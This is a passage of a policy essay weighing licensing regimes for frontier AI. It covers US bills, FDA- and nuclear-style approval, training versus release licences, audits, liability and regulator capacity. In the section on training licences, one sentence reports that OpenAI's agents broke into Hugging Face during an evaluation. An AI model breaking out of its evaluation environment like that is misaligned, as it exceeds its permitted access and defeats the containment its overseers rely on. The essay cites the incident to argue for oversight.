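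The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would block much of California's plan by stopping states from adding duties for frontier developers on transparency, independent verification or incident reporting. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. The same dispute arose over the Great American AI Act, the June draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, called the draft's three-year override of state laws a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override state laws.

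### The argument for asking first

Licensing became a serious proposal in 2023. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability. In July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which is still the usual starting point for the licensing debate. They described three problems: dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably keep a released model from causing harm, and models spread quickly through publication, copying or theft. They wanted governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly through licences.

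The argument for licensing before release is that some harms can't be reversed. If a developer can withdraw a model within minutes and the worst harm is a few thousand bad medical answers, a regulator can reasonably allow the release and monitor it. If the developer publishes the weights, or the harm could be an epidemic, acting afterwards is no use. This argument supports licensing some models and some kinds of release much better than it supports licensing every model above a computing threshold.

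Legislators soon proposed similar ideas. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing. The incidents of summer 2026 widened support for these ideas. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, called for binding, government-written standards and for mandatory independent evaluations before a company deploys a model, even internally.

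*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows directly from nuclear oversight. Government scientists and security agencies would define AI hazard levels within six months, with safeguards to match each one, and federal examiners would work inside the leading companies. The examiners are the better half of the idea because they would see internal use and half-finished models, which a review at release would miss. The hazard levels will be harder to define, because the Energy Department can sort nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, and AI has no equivalent quantity.

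### A licence to train or a licence to release

Before training there is no model to test, so an authority could examine only the company's security, its plan for containing the model during tests and its forecast of what the model will be able to do. The authority would therefore mostly assess the company before granting a training licence and the model before granting a release licence. The Supreme Court accepted a similar division for the Detroit reactor.

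The argument for regulating at the training stage is that some of the danger comes before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a thief can steal a model's weights on the day training ends. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol before training started. Complying with a review at that stage also costs a company less, because it has not yet made the kind of investment that the unions in the Detroit case expected to sway the regulator.

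But a training licence needs a trigger that both sides can measure in advance, and the only good candidate is computing power. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended it as a first filter for choosing models to examine more closely, but warned against using it to measure risk directly. A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If developers need a third as much computing each year as the year before to reach the same ability, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 2.2 × 10²⁵ in two years, well under the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The bill would let the Under Secretary raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it.

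The two licences should probably have different requirements. A company could get permission to train fairly easily if its security and containment were sound, then face a demanding review before using the model for real work, inside or outside the company. Permission to train should not depend on proof that the finished model will be safe, because that evidence cannot exist yet.

### Approval on the model of medicines

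Medicine already has such a sequence. An American drug company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it first tests a new drug on people, and can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. It then runs larger and larger trials and applies for permission to sell the drug.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, calls this "approval regulation". The government sets a minimum of experiments and makes the licence depend on them. His history shows that the power to refuse matters even when the agency rarely uses it, because companies plan their research around what the reviewers will accept. That may be the best reason to use approval regulation for AI. AI developers now largely choose their own tests. If release depended on a controlled trial like the one with 153 novices, companies with billions at stake would have a reason to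 pay for bigger and faster trials.

Yet in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell concluded that simply copying the FDA's drug approval process would suit frontier AI poorly. A model is harder to define as a product than a fixed molecule is, because its abilities change with its tools and instructions. Harm from a drug falls mostly on the patients who take it, and a trial can count it, but AI can harm people who never used it, possibly in ways nobody thought to measure. Responsibility also shifts between a model's developer and the many companies that build on it.

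The FDA also approves a drug for a particular use. Doctors may prescribe it for others, but the evidence covers only the approved one. Almost all uses of a general-purpose model would lack such evidence, since no trial could cover more than a small fraction of what people ask it to do. An authority could instead approve specific uses, such as prescribing acne cream or running a company's payments, and separately review the few dangers that could arise in any use. Carpenter and Ezell leave room for something like this, since they thought regulators could learn from other forms of AI regulation, and from better tests, before attempting full approval.

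### Disclosure, audits and liability instead

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), by Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues, reviews the main options for regulating AI. People often cite it as an argument against licensing, but it criticizes disclosure, registration and audits almost as strongly. Each tool can fail to address the harm that prompted it, and each needs technical methods and government staff that may not exist. Guha and his colleagues were more hopeful about narrower steps, such as systems for reporting harmful incidents.

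Incident reports deserve more attention in the debate over licensing AI. Regulators would have to decide whether to license a new system before it has an operating record, and incident reports are how that record would be built. They can also cover harms that nobody predicted. However, they can't prevent a first disaster, and they depend on companies noticing incidents and being willing to report them.

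Audits are quicker to set up than a licensing agency, but the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire their own verifiers, and a congressional watchdog would report each year on whether those verifiers were independent. It would be simpler for the government to assign a verifier and charge the developer for the work.

Liability works best for frequent, moderate harms and gives companies too little incentive to prevent catastrophes. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the company has $50 billion in assets. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can expect to pay only $50 million, so it has a financial reason to spend at most a twentieth of what preventing the harm is worth. Compulsory insurance would narrow that gap only if insurers could price the risk, and they,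 like regulators, have no operating record to work from.

These tools are adequate for most AI systems and probably better than a licence. They fail where a single event could cause harm that is too large to compensate or happens too fast to stop.

### Refusing a whole class

Under a licensing system, an applicant could, in principle, produce enough evidence to win approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar reject that premise for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

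A reasonable argument for this is that if no existing test could show that such a system would stay under control, case-by-case review would only give companies repeated chances to wear down the reviewers. Governments sometimes rule out a whole class of applications. Since 2015, Congress has barred the FDA from considering trials that would create a pregnancy from a gene-edited embryo.

A ban on superintelligence is hard to define. An official can tell whether an embryo has edited genes, but nobody can test for superintelligence before it exists, so the bill has to list precursors. Developers can design around a narrow list, but a broad one will catch ordinary products, as Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Recursive self-improvement is a better target because it is an activity, which inspectors could look for in a company's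 records. But AI already does much of the coding and research behind new models, so the law would still have to specify how much human involvement is enough.

### Who would do the reviewing

Critics of licensing often object first that the regulator would lack the resources, and current budgets support the objection. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, has an appropriation of $15 million, according to Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). That is about a quarter of what the NRC's staff time for an average reactor design certification would cost at 2024 rates. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, it would pay for 60 people and leave nothing for computers. The UK AI Security Institute is larger, with more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year as of 2025. Both have access to unreleased models by agreement with the developers,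 and neither has the power to license them.

Funding is easier to fix. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay experts above normal government rates. That month the House Science Committee also advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Congress could also require applicants to pay fees, as they do at the NRC. An average design certification costs about $57 million. An AI review at that price would cost less than 0.6 percent of the $10 billion that a developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has spent in three years.

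*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes its regulator in a single line among the definitions, then gives it 180 days to write the main rules. The NRC took about seven years to produce Part 53, even with thousands of staff and half a century of practice. Some of that time was surely unnecessary, but a new office with no employees and only 180 days seems likely to copy whatever the companies already do.

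There may also be too few good tests for any staff to run. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, uses this shortage to defend private verifiers. It argues that the strongest independent work comes from a few small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate, and that a guaranteed market would bring in talent and investment. That seems right about testing, but it doesn't follow that the same private groups should decide whether the results are good enough, since that is a judgement about how much risk the public should bear.

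### Incumbents and developers abroad

A $57 million review would be trivial for the largest companies, but would use more than a quarter of the money raised by a start-up with $200 million in funding. Leading companies also help write the rules. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June, on the same day as Trump's order. People are right to be suspicious when a company asks for regulation that its smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

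The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid shutting out smaller developers by exempting them from the heavier duties. But spending is a poor guide to danger, because distilled models can be dangerous even though they are cheap to make. A licensing authority could instead apply the same safety standard to every dangerous model and charge small applicants less for the review. The public would then pay for some start-ups' tests, which is a fair price for keeping the market open. Voluntary schemes raise a similar competition problem, because under the June order the government and the developers together choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to the strongest models.

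Licensing might also push developers abroad. A training licence is more likely to do this than a release licence, because a company can avoid it by renting computers in another country but still wants to sell to American or European customers. The EU already applies its rules to any model on its market, wherever the developer trained it. A country with a large enough market can do the same with a licence.

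The main gap in national licensing is that it cannot keep out models whose weights are published abroad. If a foreign developer posts a dangerous model online, domestic companies will reasonably complain that they are following rules that do not protect anyone. Licensing can still keep the most capable domestic models from adding to the danger, and it gains time if foreign models are some months behind, but it cannot replace agreements with other governments.

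### Approval without understanding

I expect engineers to object most strongly that official approval could make people less careful. Khan (2026) found in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the main requirements in OpenAI's blueprint rely on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. A licensing authority would lack the same methods. If it approved models anyway, customers might drop their own checks, and a developer might cite the licence in court after an accident.

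Drug approval does not rule out serious dangers either. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and millions of people took it before its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The trial could find the danger because the drug had stayed the same for five years, and no frontier model stays in use unchanged for that long.

An authority can limit the damage by publishing what its evidence covers and what it doesn't, letting licences expire after months instead of decades, and leaving developers liable for harm. It could also publish a forecast of each model's failures and later compare it with what happened, so that people could see how far to trust its approvals.

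None of that helps if nobody can measure the dangerous ability the authority has to decide about. The authority then has to refuse a license, or allow only uses so restricted that the ability hardly matters. Companies would call this a ban in effect, and for some models it would be. But under most of the current bills, a company could release the model even though nobody can measure the ability.
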